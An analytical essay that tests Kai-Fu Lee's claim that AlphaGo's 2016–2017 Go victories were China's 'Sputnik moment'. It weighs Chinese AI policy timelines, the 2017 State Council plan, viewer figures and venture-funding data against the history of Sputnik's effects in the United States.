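# AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment": Kai-Fu Lee's claim and the evidence

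## What Lee claimed, and what the comparison with Sputnik means

AlphaGo is a computer program built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, then among the strongest players in the world, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's centre of AI innovation by 2030. The computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee linked these events in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), writing that AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik moment". A Sputnik moment is a visible foreign technical success that shocks a country into a national effort to catch up, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik is usually said to have shocked the United States in October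 1957.

Journalists had published the comparison with Sputnik by July 2017, before Lee's book came out. Lee turned it into an argument by laying out a sequence of causes that readers can check.

Lee, a native of Taiwan, earned a doctorate in speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, worked for Apple and Microsoft, and ran Google's business in China. In 2009 he left Google to found Sinovation Ventures, a venture-capital firm in Beijing. *Thoughts On The AI Superpowers From The Person Who Understands Them Best* (High, 2018) reports that it had grown to a $2 billion fund with a third of its money in AI. In Frontline's television documentary *In the Age of AI* (2019), Lee says the firm's holdings include six AI companies worth at least a billion dollars each. He had also been a commentator on AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol. He saw the boom up close and stood to gain from it, so his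 account is good evidence about the mood among Chinese technology investors, but weaker evidence about what motivated the State Council.

### Go and the two matches

A machine's victory at Go was bound to mean more in China than in the United States. Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and over 40 million people play it, according to DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo (Silver and Hassabis, 2016). Lee adds that it was one of four arts that scholars in ancient China had to master. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos says in the Frontline film that people in China, Japan and South Korea learn strategy from the game and find something almost spiritual in it.

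AlphaGo won the first match, held in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, by four games to one. The second match took place in Wuzhen, China, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. AlphaGo won all three games, the first by half a point. Many observers saw the event as an attempt by Google to win goodwill and return to the Chinese market, which its search engine had left in 2010. The Chinese Go Association helped to organise the event, which is one problem with the comparison, because the US government did not help to launch Sputnik.

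Go was hard for computers because it has too many possible games to search. A game lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences. Chess programs handle a similar problem by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the position they reach, but researchers had believed that no such scoring was feasible for Go. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained neural networks to score Go positions. They first trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from games between people, until it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and shifted towards the moves that won. From 30 million positions, each taken from a different game of this self-play, a "value network" learned to estimate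 who would win. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead many times, each time following the moves with the highest total of average result so far and a bonus. The bonus was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the first, human-trained network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. At the end of each sequence, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

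Dean (2026), who teaches the subject at Cornell, calls the techniques behind AlphaGo "fairly standard" in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. DeepMind's contribution was to combine them at very large scale and with careful engineering. Hardly anyone had expected the combination to work so soon. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the day, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat a top player without a head start. The next year AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, a feat that Silver and colleagues described as "previously thought to be at least a decade away". They published their method in *Nature* in January 2016, six weeks before the Seoul match. Any Chinese laboratory that wanted to catch up could start by reading the paper, whereas American engineers had no such paper on the Soviet rocket.

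### Lee's argument

During the Ke Jie match, Lee was in his office in Zhongguancun, the Beijing district known as China's Silicon Valley. He writes that some Americans saw AlphaGo as another conquest by the Western companies that already dominated the internet, but that to the people around him the victories were "both a challenge and an inspiration". By his account, China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" after the first match, in March 2016. Investors and the government poured money into start-ups, students enrolled in advanced courses, and founders rebuilt their companies around AI or, he admits, simply rebranded them. The government released the 2017 plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last defeat.

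Lee writes that the buzz in China "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik", though it spurred the country's technology community into action. Others who adopted the phrase left out this qualification. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2020), which cites Lee's book, describes Lee Sedol's defeat as a jolt as dramatic as the satellite's launch. Paul Mozur of the *New York Times*, interviewed by Frontline, describes a shock to the government, where Lee describes one to the technology community. In Mozur's reading, officials could not accept a foreign company "showing us up at our own game", and the government "kind of woke up".

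The dates in Lee's account need some care. A review from *The Economist*, reprinted in the Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2018), dates the Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017, the day of Ke Jie's last game. The 2017 plan is dated 8 July, six weeks later. That is very little time for a cabinet to develop and approve a national strategy, so if either match prompted the plan, it was probably the one in Seoul, sixteen months before the plan. This fits Lee's own account, in which the fever starts in 2016. Lee is less clear about whether the investment or the policy came first. He presents the record venture investment of 2017 as a response to the plan's call, although more than half of that year had passed when the plan came out.

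### What Sputnik did in the United States

In Lee's brief, familiar account, Sputnik alarmed the American public, led to the creation of NASA, brought federal money for mathematics and science teaching, and started a space race that put Americans on the moon twelve years later. Historians have disputed much of this account, and measuring AlphaGo against an exaggerated version of Sputnik's effects would be the wrong test.

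Historians disagree even about how alarmed Americans were. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 study of the president, sets out two readings. Robert Divine faults Eisenhower for failing to reassure a frightened country. Yanek Mieczkowski holds that most Americans never panicked, and that politicians and the press created the crisis, helped by a defence industry and scientists who hoped for money. A survey from the time supports Mieczkowski. It found that 95% of Americans knew of Sputnik, but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80% believed that their country was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Some of the answers date from after the first American satellite reached orbit, which must have calmed people. NASA's history of the period records that the outcry took several days to build. Some people also encouraged it for political gain. In *Shooting the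 Moon*, the historian Walter McDougall quotes a memorandum in which an aide told Senator Lyndon Johnson that the issue, properly handled, would "elect you President".

The United States had already been running a satellite programme for about two years when Sputnik launched. In September 1956 an army rocket had flown high enough to put a satellite in orbit, but the army had orders not to try. According to Begley (2007), in *The Real Sputnik Story*, Eisenhower's advisers saw an advantage in coming second, because once a Soviet satellite had passed over other countries, Moscow could hardly object to American reconnaissance satellites doing the same.

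Sputnik won support for proposals that already existed, and the education law is the clearest example. The Senate had passed bills for federal school funding in three successive Congresses, and the House had let every one of them die, according to a Senate history page quoted by STS Infrastructures. Eisenhower's secretary for education, Marion Folsom, later recalled that the administration had turned its attention to mathematics and science before the launch. After the launch, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee in charge, suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure. *Stewart E. McClure*, an oral history from the Senate Historical Office, traces the law to this suggestion. The bill's sponsors renamed it the National Defense Education Act. One of them, Representative Carl Elliott, was holding hearings on education when the news of Sputnik came. In WHYY's *Why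 Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, an aide who was with him recalled his saying, "This is our chance to do something." Eisenhower signed the act in September 1958.

Defence spending followed a similar course. The government had raised its spending on missiles from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, the year of the launch. Afterwards the defence budget grew by about $2 billion. *Eisenhower for Our Time* attributes this increase to Sputnik, a leaked report on Soviet strength, and the Democrats' talk of a "missile gap". The panel behind the report had wanted $3–5 billion a year.

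NASA is the strongest example of something Sputnik created. In February 1958 Eisenhower still preferred to leave all space work with the military. By the end of July, under pressure from rival bills in Congress and on the advice of his scientists, he had signed the law that set up NASA as a civilian agency. Even then, the government built it on an existing aeronautics committee that dated from 1915. The moon landing is a more distant effect. Begley writes that without Sputnik there would have been no Apollo programme, which may well be true, but Eisenhower's successor, John F. Kennedy, chose that goal only in 1961, when he wanted a quick way to upstage the Soviets after the failed invasion of Cuba.

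Sputnik, then, mostly accelerated work already under way in the United States, though it also led to one new institution and a good deal of opportunism. If AlphaGo had the same effect in China, there should be evidence of Chinese AI programmes that began before March 2016, and of officials or scientists who already had proposals prepared. Such evidence would count against the popular view that China was doing little in AI before AlphaGo, but not against Lee's claim.

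### The steps of the claim, and three ways to read it

In Lee's account, AlphaGo wins a match, the public pays attention, private money flows into AI, and the state decides to make AI a national priority. One step need not have caused the next. Officials may have drawn conclusions from the Seoul match without prompting from the public, or the excitement may have been real but had no effect on government.

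Lee himself also supplies a rival explanation. AlphaGo was one product of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and he notes that such programs had also become better than people at recognising faces and speech. Those advances alone gave Chinese investors and planners reason to move into AI. In that case, both the match and the mobilization would be results of deep learning, and the match need not have caused the mobilization.

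The claim can be read in three ways. In the strong version, AlphaGo caused the mobilization, and China would not have made a national effort of this kind at this time without the matches. In the moderate version, AlphaGo sped up work that had already begun and made it a higher priority. In the weak version, AlphaGo only gave that work a public symbol. The Chinese evidence should look different depending on which version is true.

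| Version | Timing | Rank and budget | Testimony of those involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | No serious national planning for AI before March 2016; drafting starts soon after a match | AI rises from a minor topic to a top priority, with new money | The drafters name the matches as their reason for starting |
| Moderate | Programmes and proposals exist before March 2016; the pace picks up afterwards | Existing work moves to a higher level of government or gains its own funding after a match | The drafters describe earlier plans and say that the matches won over their superiors or cut short the wait |
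| Weak | Work keeps to a schedule set before the matches | Rank and money follow from decisions already taken | The drafters mention AlphaGo as an illustration and trace their decisions to other causes |

Documents from before March 2016 can refute the strong version almost by themselves. It is harder to tell the moderate version from the weak one, because a programme that rose in rank after the match might have risen anyway. That distinction depends largely on testimony, which is suspect because AlphaGo makes a good story and anyone who wanted money for AI in 2016 had a motive to tell it. But this motive does not prove the weak version. McClure's memorandum was also opportunistic, and it helped to get a law through a Congress that had blocked such laws for years. If Chinese scientists used Lee Sedol's defeat to argue for funding and the argument worked, then the match was a cause of what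 followed, whatever they privately thought of it.

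## Did AlphaGo prompt the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan?

The 2017 plan called for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set output targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan for 2020, 400 billion for 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the time) for 2030. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, compared these figures with a market researcher's estimate for 2017 and found that the 2020 target required the industry to grow tenfold in three years.

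*Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) is an English version of the plan, which opens with the drafters' reasons for it. They wrote that the mobile internet, big data, supercomputing and brain research had brought AI to a new stage, and that the major developed countries had made it a national strategy and were trying to take the lead. They also wrote that China's economy needed a new engine, that its ageing population needed better public services, and that AI would help the government maintain "social stability". The plan doesn't mention AlphaGo, but that proves little, because a cabinet notice to provinces and ministries would be unlikely to credit a Google product with inspiring it. The dates of earlier documents are better evidence of whether AlphaGo prompted the plan.

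### Chinese AI policy before the Seoul match

*How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017) traces state support for AI to February 2006, when the State Council put smart robots and smart sensors among the technologies favoured in its fifteen-year science plan. In 2015 the State Council issued "Internet Plus", a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy. Four agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, but its Chinese text presents it as a way to carry out Internet Plus. CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* describes the plan as one of China's earliest national strategies for the industry. The plan aimed for a market on the order of 100 billion yuan by 2018, and for Chinese technology that kept pace with the rest of the world.

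Companies and scientists were lobbying too. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed AI project called "China Brain". Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences sought support for a separate project in brain science under the same name, for which they hoped to get as much as $1 billion, according to Wu, Wang and Pan (2017), in *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?*

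The most useful document on the question is a newspaper article, *围棋人机大战* ("The man–machine Go match"; Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The first game in Seoul, on 9 March 2016, fell during the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main advisory body, where many leading scientists and technology executives have seats. Reporters from *Science and Technology Daily* asked scientists and executives there about the result and filed the story the same day, and the paper printed it the next morning.

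The reporters also spoke to Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a body of elected engineers that advises the government. Pan said the result showed that AI had grown stronger, and that the academy was already launching an "AI 2.0" plan to seize the technological high ground of the age. The academy could not have planned and launched a research programme in an afternoon, so AI 2.0 must have existed before the match. The reporters added that AI already had a place in national strategy. They noted that the draft Five-Year Plan for 2016–2020, then before the legislature, called for commercial use of AI in every field and for making AI a new source of growth.

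These two facts refute the strong version of Lee's claim, that AlphaGo caused the mobilization. The article also contains an early form of the moderate version, that the match sped up existing work. Yi Jianqiang, a researcher at the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, thought the match might act as a "detonator" for AI and draw more people into research, a metaphor that implies the groundwork was already in place. Xin Yingmei, who chaired a software company, expected Chinese developers to treat AI as a field in which to catch up. But the physicist Pan Jianwei found nothing surprising in the victory, and the computer scientist Lin Huimin warned against exaggerating its significance.

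A story in the same issue of the newspaper suggests that these reactions were not unusual, and that Chinese scientists often cited foreign successes when asking for money. American physicists had just announced the detection of gravitational waves, and Zhang Xinmin, a physicist at the Academy of Sciences, said that many people had asked him why it was America again. He used the question to argue for large Chinese research installations, one of which he hoped to build in Tibet.

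### How AI 2.0 became the 2017 plan

The earliest firm date for AI 2.0 is the day of Pan Yunhe's remark. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* hints at an earlier start by giving the plan's span as "2015–2030". The article covers a 2020 paper by Chinese researchers, many of whom had worked on the 2017 plan. The span may mean that the work began in 2015, or only that someone counted from the end of the previous Five-Year Plan.

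By September 2016 the programme had official backing. Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a notice about one member of the academy's expert committee for AI 2.0, reports that the academy founded the committee on 1 September. It also reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the academy to write a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. In awkward English, the notice adds that "the governor of China", presumably a national leader, had approved the idea, but it gives no name or date. The approval could therefore have come before the Seoul match or in the six months after it. If it came after, AlphaGo may have contributed to it.

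The 2017 plan took much of its content from AI 2.0. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), Pan proposed five lines of research: drawing knowledge from big data, pooling the intelligence of crowds online, combining text with images and sound, joining human and machine intelligence, and building autonomous systems. All five are themes of the plan's central research project. Deep reinforcement learning, the training through self-play that made AlphaGo so strong, gets much less space, which suggests that even if the drafters were reacting to AlphaGo, they were not trying to copy it. It appears in a long list under the sixth of eight areas of theory, where the English translation calls it "deep intensive learning".

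Pan's argument for AI 2.0 also gives AlphaGo a small role. He writes that the match "shocked much of the media", and he uses the program as an example of turning data into knowledge, much as he uses Wikipedia as an example of crowd intelligence. He attributes the new stage mainly to the spread of networks and sensors, the growth of data, and demand from cities, hospitals and factories. He argues that such conditions have always driven AI more strongly than research has. This fits the weak version of the claim, in which AlphaGo is only a symbol. But Pan was writing in English, for engineers, about why the field was changing, and he might have given a minister a different explanation.

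The table sets out the main steps, with dates from Ding, He, the university's notice and the newspaper.

| Date | Step | Time since the Seoul match |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The State Council issues "Internet Plus" | Before |
| Early March 2016 | The draft Five-Year Plan names AI; the academy is launching AI 2.0 | Before |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue the three-year AI plan | 2 months |
| July 2016 | The government announces fifteen megaprojects, without AI | 4 months |
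| September 2016 | The academy founds its AI 2.0 expert committee | 6 months |
| November 2016 | A State Council plan for emerging industries ranks AI sixth of 69 tasks | 8 months |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the sixteenth megaproject | 11 months |
| March 2017 | The premier's annual report names AI for the first time; the science minister announces a coming AI plan | 12 months |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council signs the 2017 plan | 16 months |

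The July 2016 list of megaprojects, which are research programmes with top national priority and their own funding, included quantum communication, neuroscience and cybersecurity but not AI. This is evidence against Kai-Fu Lee's claim, because if Lee Sedol's defeat in March had shocked China's leaders, one would expect them to have included AI by July. The most likely explanation for the omission is that the academy's proposal was not ready, since its expert committee did not yet exist. AI became a megaproject in February 2017, eleven months after the match, which is close to the ten months between Sputnik and the law creating NASA. That pace is consistent with a Sputnik moment, but also with a proposal moving through the bureaucracy at an ordinary speed.

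The State Council signed the plan 480 days after the Seoul match and 42 days after Ke Jie's last game. Ke Jie's defeat may have hurried the signature or the publicity, but it cannot have prompted the plan, because the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised it in March 2017. A *New York Times* article published on the day of Ke Jie's last game, and quoted in Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, reported that the government was preparing a multibillion-dollar AI programme.

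### The evidence that AlphaGo mattered

The best testimony for Kai-Fu Lee's claim comes from a *New York Times* article published the same day as the plan, which Gotchamobi reprinted as *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*. It cites two professors who had advised the government on AI, both of whom said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. The journalist describes the event as "a sort of Sputnik moment" that opened the way for new funding.

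These advisers were closer to the decision than Lee was, and they singled out the match that fits the dates. But the article does not name them, as Quartz pointed out at the time, so nobody can check what part they played. Professors who advise on AI funding also stand to benefit from the story. Their testimony has spread so widely that it can look like several independent accounts, which may all go back to two people. Ding cites the article when he says that AlphaGo led officials to reconsider their AI strategy immediately, which is more than the professors are reported to have said. Paul Mozur, who wrote the article, also told Frontline that the government "kind of woke up". The professors described money flowing into an existing discipline, which supports the moderate version of the claim better than the strong one.

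Evidence from the Chinese military does not depend on the professors. In April 2016, within weeks of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, military scholars held a workshop on the match and what it meant for command and decision-making. Ding, drawing on the work of the analyst Elsa Kania, reports that participants included people from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. So at least one part of the state took the match seriously for its own reasons, without waiting for public opinion. The 2017 plan calls for AI to support military command and war-gaming, both close to the workshop's subject. This suggests a link, but military planners had other reasons to want such tools, and no known document connects the workshop to the drafting of the plan.

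The remaining evidence is that AI became a higher priority for the government after the match. Before the match, AI was one item among many in plans for robotics and the internet. Sixteen months later, the State Council issued a plan specifically for AI. AlphaGo is only one possible cause of this change.

### Other explanations

American policy is another possible influence. In 2014 the US Defense Department announced its "Third Offset" strategy to keep America's military lead through new technology. According to Ding, the Chinese military followed it closely and responded by investing more in AI, well before AlphaGo played in Seoul. Then in October 2016 the White House published the first of three reports on AI. In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Allen and Kania described these reports as a model for the Chinese plan. The 2017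 plan's wording supports their view, since its passage on foreign competition discusses governments that issue "plans and strategies" and doesn't mention companies with impressive products. A book by scholars at the Chinese company Tencent and a government research institute likewise describes China as following the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy.

But the White House reports appeared a month after the academy had founded its committee and accepted a commission to plan as far as 2030, so they cannot have prompted the work. They may well be why it became a cabinet-level national strategy, and they came at the right time to have helped get AI onto the list of megaprojects.

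Economic need explains more of the plan's content than either AlphaGo or the White House does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) places the plan within a wider economic strategy that included the industrial policy Made in China 2025 and a search for new sources of growth, and also mentions rising labour costs. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that the vice-minister of science, Wang Zhigang, presented the plan on its release as a step in China's strategy of growth through innovation. Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, makes a similar case in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). He calls the plan "not a moonshot" but a product of central planning, with a long list of aims and little on how to reach them. This weakens the comparison with the space race more than the comparison with Sputnik, since the American education law of 1958 also combined older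 aims. Economic need explains the plan's timing less well. Growth had been slowing for years, and the same need had already produced plans for robots and smart factories, so it does not explain why AI was missing from the megaprojects in July 2016 but among them in February 2017.

The science ministry's interests might explain the plan. In another part of the same analysis, Triolo and Webster argue that the ministry's influence was waning and that it drove the plan to stay relevant. The three-year plan of 2016 had divided responsibility for AI among four agencies. The 2017 plan put the office overseeing its implementation inside the science ministry, and Ding notes that it doesn't mention the other three agencies. The industry ministry issued its own AI plan that December. The science ministry had also commissioned the academy's strategy, so it had both a proposal and a motive to push for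 it. AlphaGo could still have played a role, because its victory in the spring of 2016 gave the ministry a strong argument for acting on AI, much as Sputnik had given Stewart McClure an argument for his own cause in the autumn of 1957.

The political scientist Jinghan Zeng thinks that local governments and companies were ahead of the central government, and that the national plan largely endorsed what they were already doing. A scheme he describes in Shenzhen supports this view. It had recruited foreign-trained specialists since 2011, among them the founders of AI companies. Tianjin, which Ding and the *New York Times* both cite, is a less convincing example. The city announced a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017, a month before the plan but three months after the science minister had said that a plan was coming. Local officials in China watch for such signals, so Tianjin may have been following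 the central government.

Ding's report supports the moderate version of the argument. He calls the Seoul match a turning point in China's view of AI, and he also lists as a myth the idea that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. One passage misdates both matches, putting the victory over Lee Sedol in February 2016 instead of March 2016 and the match with Ke Jie in May 2016 instead of May 2017. The wrong year makes Ke Jie's defeat seem to come before the academy's committee and more than a year before the plan, early enough to shape it.

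The moderate and weak versions of the claim differ over the approval mentioned in the university's notice. Before the match, AI 2.0 was an academy's initiative, but by September 2016 a ministry had commissioned it with a leader's consent. If the leader agreed after March because of what had happened in Seoul, Lee is right in substance. The two professors' testimony suggests this, and though it is thin evidence, no rival explanation accounts for those six months any better.

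### What became of the targets

The plan's second target date, 2025, has now passed. In October 2025, DW's *China's AI ambitions target US tech dominance* reported that Chinese AI platforms nearly matched American ones. That is close to the plan's goal for 2020, but for 2025 the plan aimed to lead in some technologies. The output targets are harder to judge because, as Ding observed, the line between the core AI industry and related industries is fuzzy, and the total depends on where one draws it.

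The Chinese government now wants AI in 90% of the economy by 2030, a goal that Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, expects it to miss. The 2017 plan listed high-end chips among the things China lacked. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the Five-Year Plan that runs to 2030 is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors.

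## Did AlphaGo move the Chinese public, investors and companies?

Kai-Fu Lee describes an AI fever that spread far beyond the State Council. He writes that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the five games against Lee Sedol, and that the fever took hold "overnight". If he is right, the match could have changed Chinese AI even if it did not influence the 2017 plan.

### How many people watched in 2016

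Lee gives no source for the 280 million. The number was in print by July 2017, more than a year before his book, when The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) mentioned "280 million live viewers" of the Seoul match without saying that they were in China. That article is not very careful, since it puts AlphaGo's most surprising move in the third game, while Google's own account of the match puts it in the second. The researcher Gabriele de Seta also gives more than 280 million Chinese viewers, but his wording is so close to Lee's that the two figures are unlikely to be independent. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AlphaGo* gives a worldwide audience of over 200 million, which doesn't fit with 280 million in China alone.

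Google published much lower numbers at the time. It estimated that 60 million people in China had watched the first game, according to *Go-playing program AlphaGo defeats human champion 4-1* (The Jakarta Post, 2016), and after the match it wrote that "tens of millions" there had watched the live streams. Google wanted publicity, so it would hardly have left out another 200 million viewers it knew about. Perhaps someone added up the audiences of the separate games. Five games at 60 million each would make 300 million, but this would count anyone who watched all five games five times. Television may also have brought in viewers whom Google didn't count. But 280 million different people would have been more than a third of China's internet users, who numbered 730 million at the end of 2016 according to *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (McDonald, 2017).

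Lee's argument doesn't depend on the larger number. The 60 million people who watched the first game outnumber the roughly 40 million who play Go, so many viewers must have been non-players. Google also reported 200 million page views for the match's hashtag on Weibo, a Chinese service like Twitter, though one person could account for several views. On the search engine Baidu, the largest spike of 2016 in searches for "artificial intelligence" followed AlphaGo's win. Another came in October with the White House report, so AlphaGo was not the only foreign event that made Chinese people look the subject up.

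All these figures measure attention rather than opinion. American pollsters at least asked people what they thought about Sputnik. A Chinese article from March 2016 by Gao and colleagues describes heated discussion among scientists, and growing worry, about whether machines would surpass human intelligence. By contrast, Americans who worried in 1957 were worried about the Soviet Union. Also, Lee Sedol was South Korean, so Chinese viewers could watch him lose without feeling that their own country had lost.

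### The match that few Chinese people could watch

Ke Jie's match in May 2017 ought to have been the greater shock, because he was China's own champion and was playing at home. Chinese media gave it plenty of attention beforehand, according to *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (Martin, 2017). Then, shortly before the first game, the authorities banned live coverage. The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* quotes a leaked order that "no website, without exception, may carry a livestream". The text Martin quotes extends the ban to photographs and written commentary. Sixth Tone reported that neither the state broadcaster, China Central Television, nor the video site Youku showed the game, although devoted fans followed it through side channels.

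People in China could still find out who had won, though accounts differ on how much coverage there was. McDonald found that newspapers and websites reported the first defeat, but briefly and without mentioning Google. A Reuters story carried by Fortune (2017) describes the match as widely reported in local news and on social media, where Ke shared details with some 3.5 million followers.

The government never explained the ban. Google's involvement is a likelier reason than the one in Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S*, which treats the ban as Beijing's usual way of hiding a humiliation. Censors trying to hide a humiliation would have suppressed the result, but they let newspapers print it. The reports left out the name of Google, most of whose services China already blocked, and Martin points out that Google's logos were in plain view on the live stream. The state was not united in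 its view of the company, though, since Sixth Tone lists a provincial sports bureau among the event's organisers.

Whatever the reason, the ban is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 2017 match roused the public. Lee describes Ke wiping away tears at the board and an "outpouring of sympathy" from those who saw it. Some people evidently saw it, perhaps in clips, but most of the country can't have watched live. If the government had wanted to use the defeat to rally the nation, it would have televised the match.

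Fans who complained about the ban on Weibo were angry with the censors, not alarmed by an American lead. One mourned the lost chance to see "such a historic moment", and the ban may have made people more curious. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* quotes a Go teacher in Wuzhen named Qian, who had once feared that AI would be the end of the game. He was now "indifferent to the results" and was thinking about how AI could help. He is only one man, but he did not sound alarmed. If AlphaGo moved the Chinese public, it did so mainly in 2016.

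### The investment boom of 2017

Lee credits the 2017 plan with that year's record venture investment in AI. China accounted for 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, according to the research firm CB Insights, and passed the United States for the first time. Its share the year before was 11%, according to Singer.

The plan cannot have caused most of that jump, because 55% of the year had passed before it came out. If worldwide funding for AI start-ups flowed evenly through 2017 and China's share stayed at 11% until the plan, China would have needed (48 − 0.55 × 11) / 0.45, or about 93%, of the funding in the rest of the year to reach 48% overall. That isn't believable, so much of the increase must have come before the plan. Investors may have acted on the science minister's announcement in March, but Lee credits the plan itself.

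The timing also weakens the case for AlphaGo. More than nine months of 2016 remained after the Seoul match, yet China's share for that year was only 11%. If a fever had taken hold overnight, the share should have risen sooner. Some delay is unsurprising because investors need time to raise funds and negotiate, but a longer delay gave other causes more time to contribute.

One of those causes was the supply of money. In the mid-2010s China already had a fast-growing venture-capital industry, which created an average of 238 new funds a year, according to Singer. He attributes the jump in AI funding to a method that had worked for the internet economy, in which the central government signals what it wants and local governments and private investors fund it. He doesn't mention AlphaGo. His account explains well how much money was available, but less well why so much of it went into AI in 2017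 in particular.

Investment in AI was rising worldwide, and some of that increase would have reached China without AlphaGo. But a worldwide boom cannot explain why China's share grew. For every dollar that went to AI start-ups elsewhere, Chinese start-ups received about 12 cents in 2016 and 92 cents in 2017. Something specific to China contributed, and the candidates include AlphaGo, the coming plan and the new funds.

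The 48% also overstates how widely the enthusiasm had spread. CB Insights found that China accounted for only 9% of AI deals in 2017, which means that the average Chinese deal was about nine times as large as the average elsewhere. A few investors making very large investments can produce such a result, so it is poor evidence that start-ups in general were finding it easier to raise money.

### Companies older than the match

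China's best-known AI companies existed before AlphaGo played in Seoul. The speech-recognition company iFlytek was founded in 1999, and the face-recognition companies Megvii and SenseTime in 2011 and 2014. Baidu opened a deep learning institute in 2013. These companies worked on speech and images, where deep learning was already producing things they could sell, so they hardly needed AlphaGo as proof that the method worked. AlphaGo could still have helped them raise money and find customers.

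Ding reports that more Chinese AI companies were founded, and more money was invested, in 2014–16 than in all earlier years combined. Twenty-six of those thirty-six months had passed before the Seoul match, so the boom was probably already under way. The three-year total cannot prove this, however, because a rush of new companies in late 2016 could have produced the same result.

Even yearly figures would need careful interpretation because, as Lee admits, some companies rebranded themselves as AI companies. A data business that started in 2013 and began calling itself an AI company in 2016 would appear in the figures as an AI company founded in 2013. Founding dates could therefore hide some of AlphaGo's effect. Counting such companies could also overstate the industry's size if they had changed little besides what they called themselves.

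AlphaGo drew at least one direct response from China. On 31 March 2016, sixteen days after the last game in Seoul, Fortune's *This Chinese AI Team Is Taking on Google's AlphaGo* reported that a Chinese team planned to challenge the program. This is the kind of rivalry one would expect from the Sputnik comparison. The plan also suggests that some people in China already thought they could build such a program, which fits the moderate version of Lee's claim.

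### How one could isolate AlphaGo's effect

Lee's evidence is that the boom followed the match. Showing that the match contributed to it would require estimating what would have happened without the match.

South Korea offers a partial comparison. A South Korean player lost the match, and three major television networks there showed the final game live. De Seta writes that the match spurred the South Korean government to invest 1 trillion won in AI research, worth more than $800 million at the time. This makes Lee's claim about China more plausible, but it doesn't show that China also responded with money, and South Korea had a stronger reason to react.

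In 2006, according to Gao and colleagues, a computer built by the Chinese company Inspur narrowly beat five grandmasters of Chinese chess, 11–9. Nobody dates China's AI boom from that result, so a machine's victory over Chinese masters at a traditional game was evidently not enough to start one. Unlike Inspur's computer, AlphaGo was foreign and used deep learning, which had commercial uses by 2016. Lee's comparison with Sputnik requires AlphaGo's foreign origin to have mattered. If only the deep learning mattered, Chinese investors were responding to a promising technology, as investors did elsewhere.

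A better test would compare monthly funding for Chinese AI start-ups in 2015 and 2016 with funding for other Chinese technology start-ups, such as those in cloud computing, which could draw on the same venture funds and Internet Plus policy. If AI funding grew faster than the rest soon after March 2016, and before the White House report that October, AlphaGo would be a natural explanation. Repeating the comparison in a country where few people play Go would show how much of the gap came from worldwide enthusiasm for deep learning. Neither Lee nor Singer makes such a comparison, and the annual shares they cite are too coarse for one.

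### Where the money went

In 2018 Lee wrote that when Chinese investors, entrepreneurs and officials all focus on one industry, "they can truly shake the world". By 2025 they no longer shared that focus. The government was pressing for AI throughout the economy, but Singer reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in early 2025 was almost 50% lower than a year before. He puts second-quarter funding at $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. That figure presumably covers start-ups of every kind, since AI companies alone would not have raised that much in a quarter ten years earlier.

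Singer blames slow growth, tension with other countries and uncertainty about regulation. He also thinks the government frightened investors by showing that it was willing to crush innovative companies in the name of ideological purity. Such treatment would be hard to reconcile with a lasting national effort. He doubts that public money can replace the lost private investment, because local governments are deep in debt.

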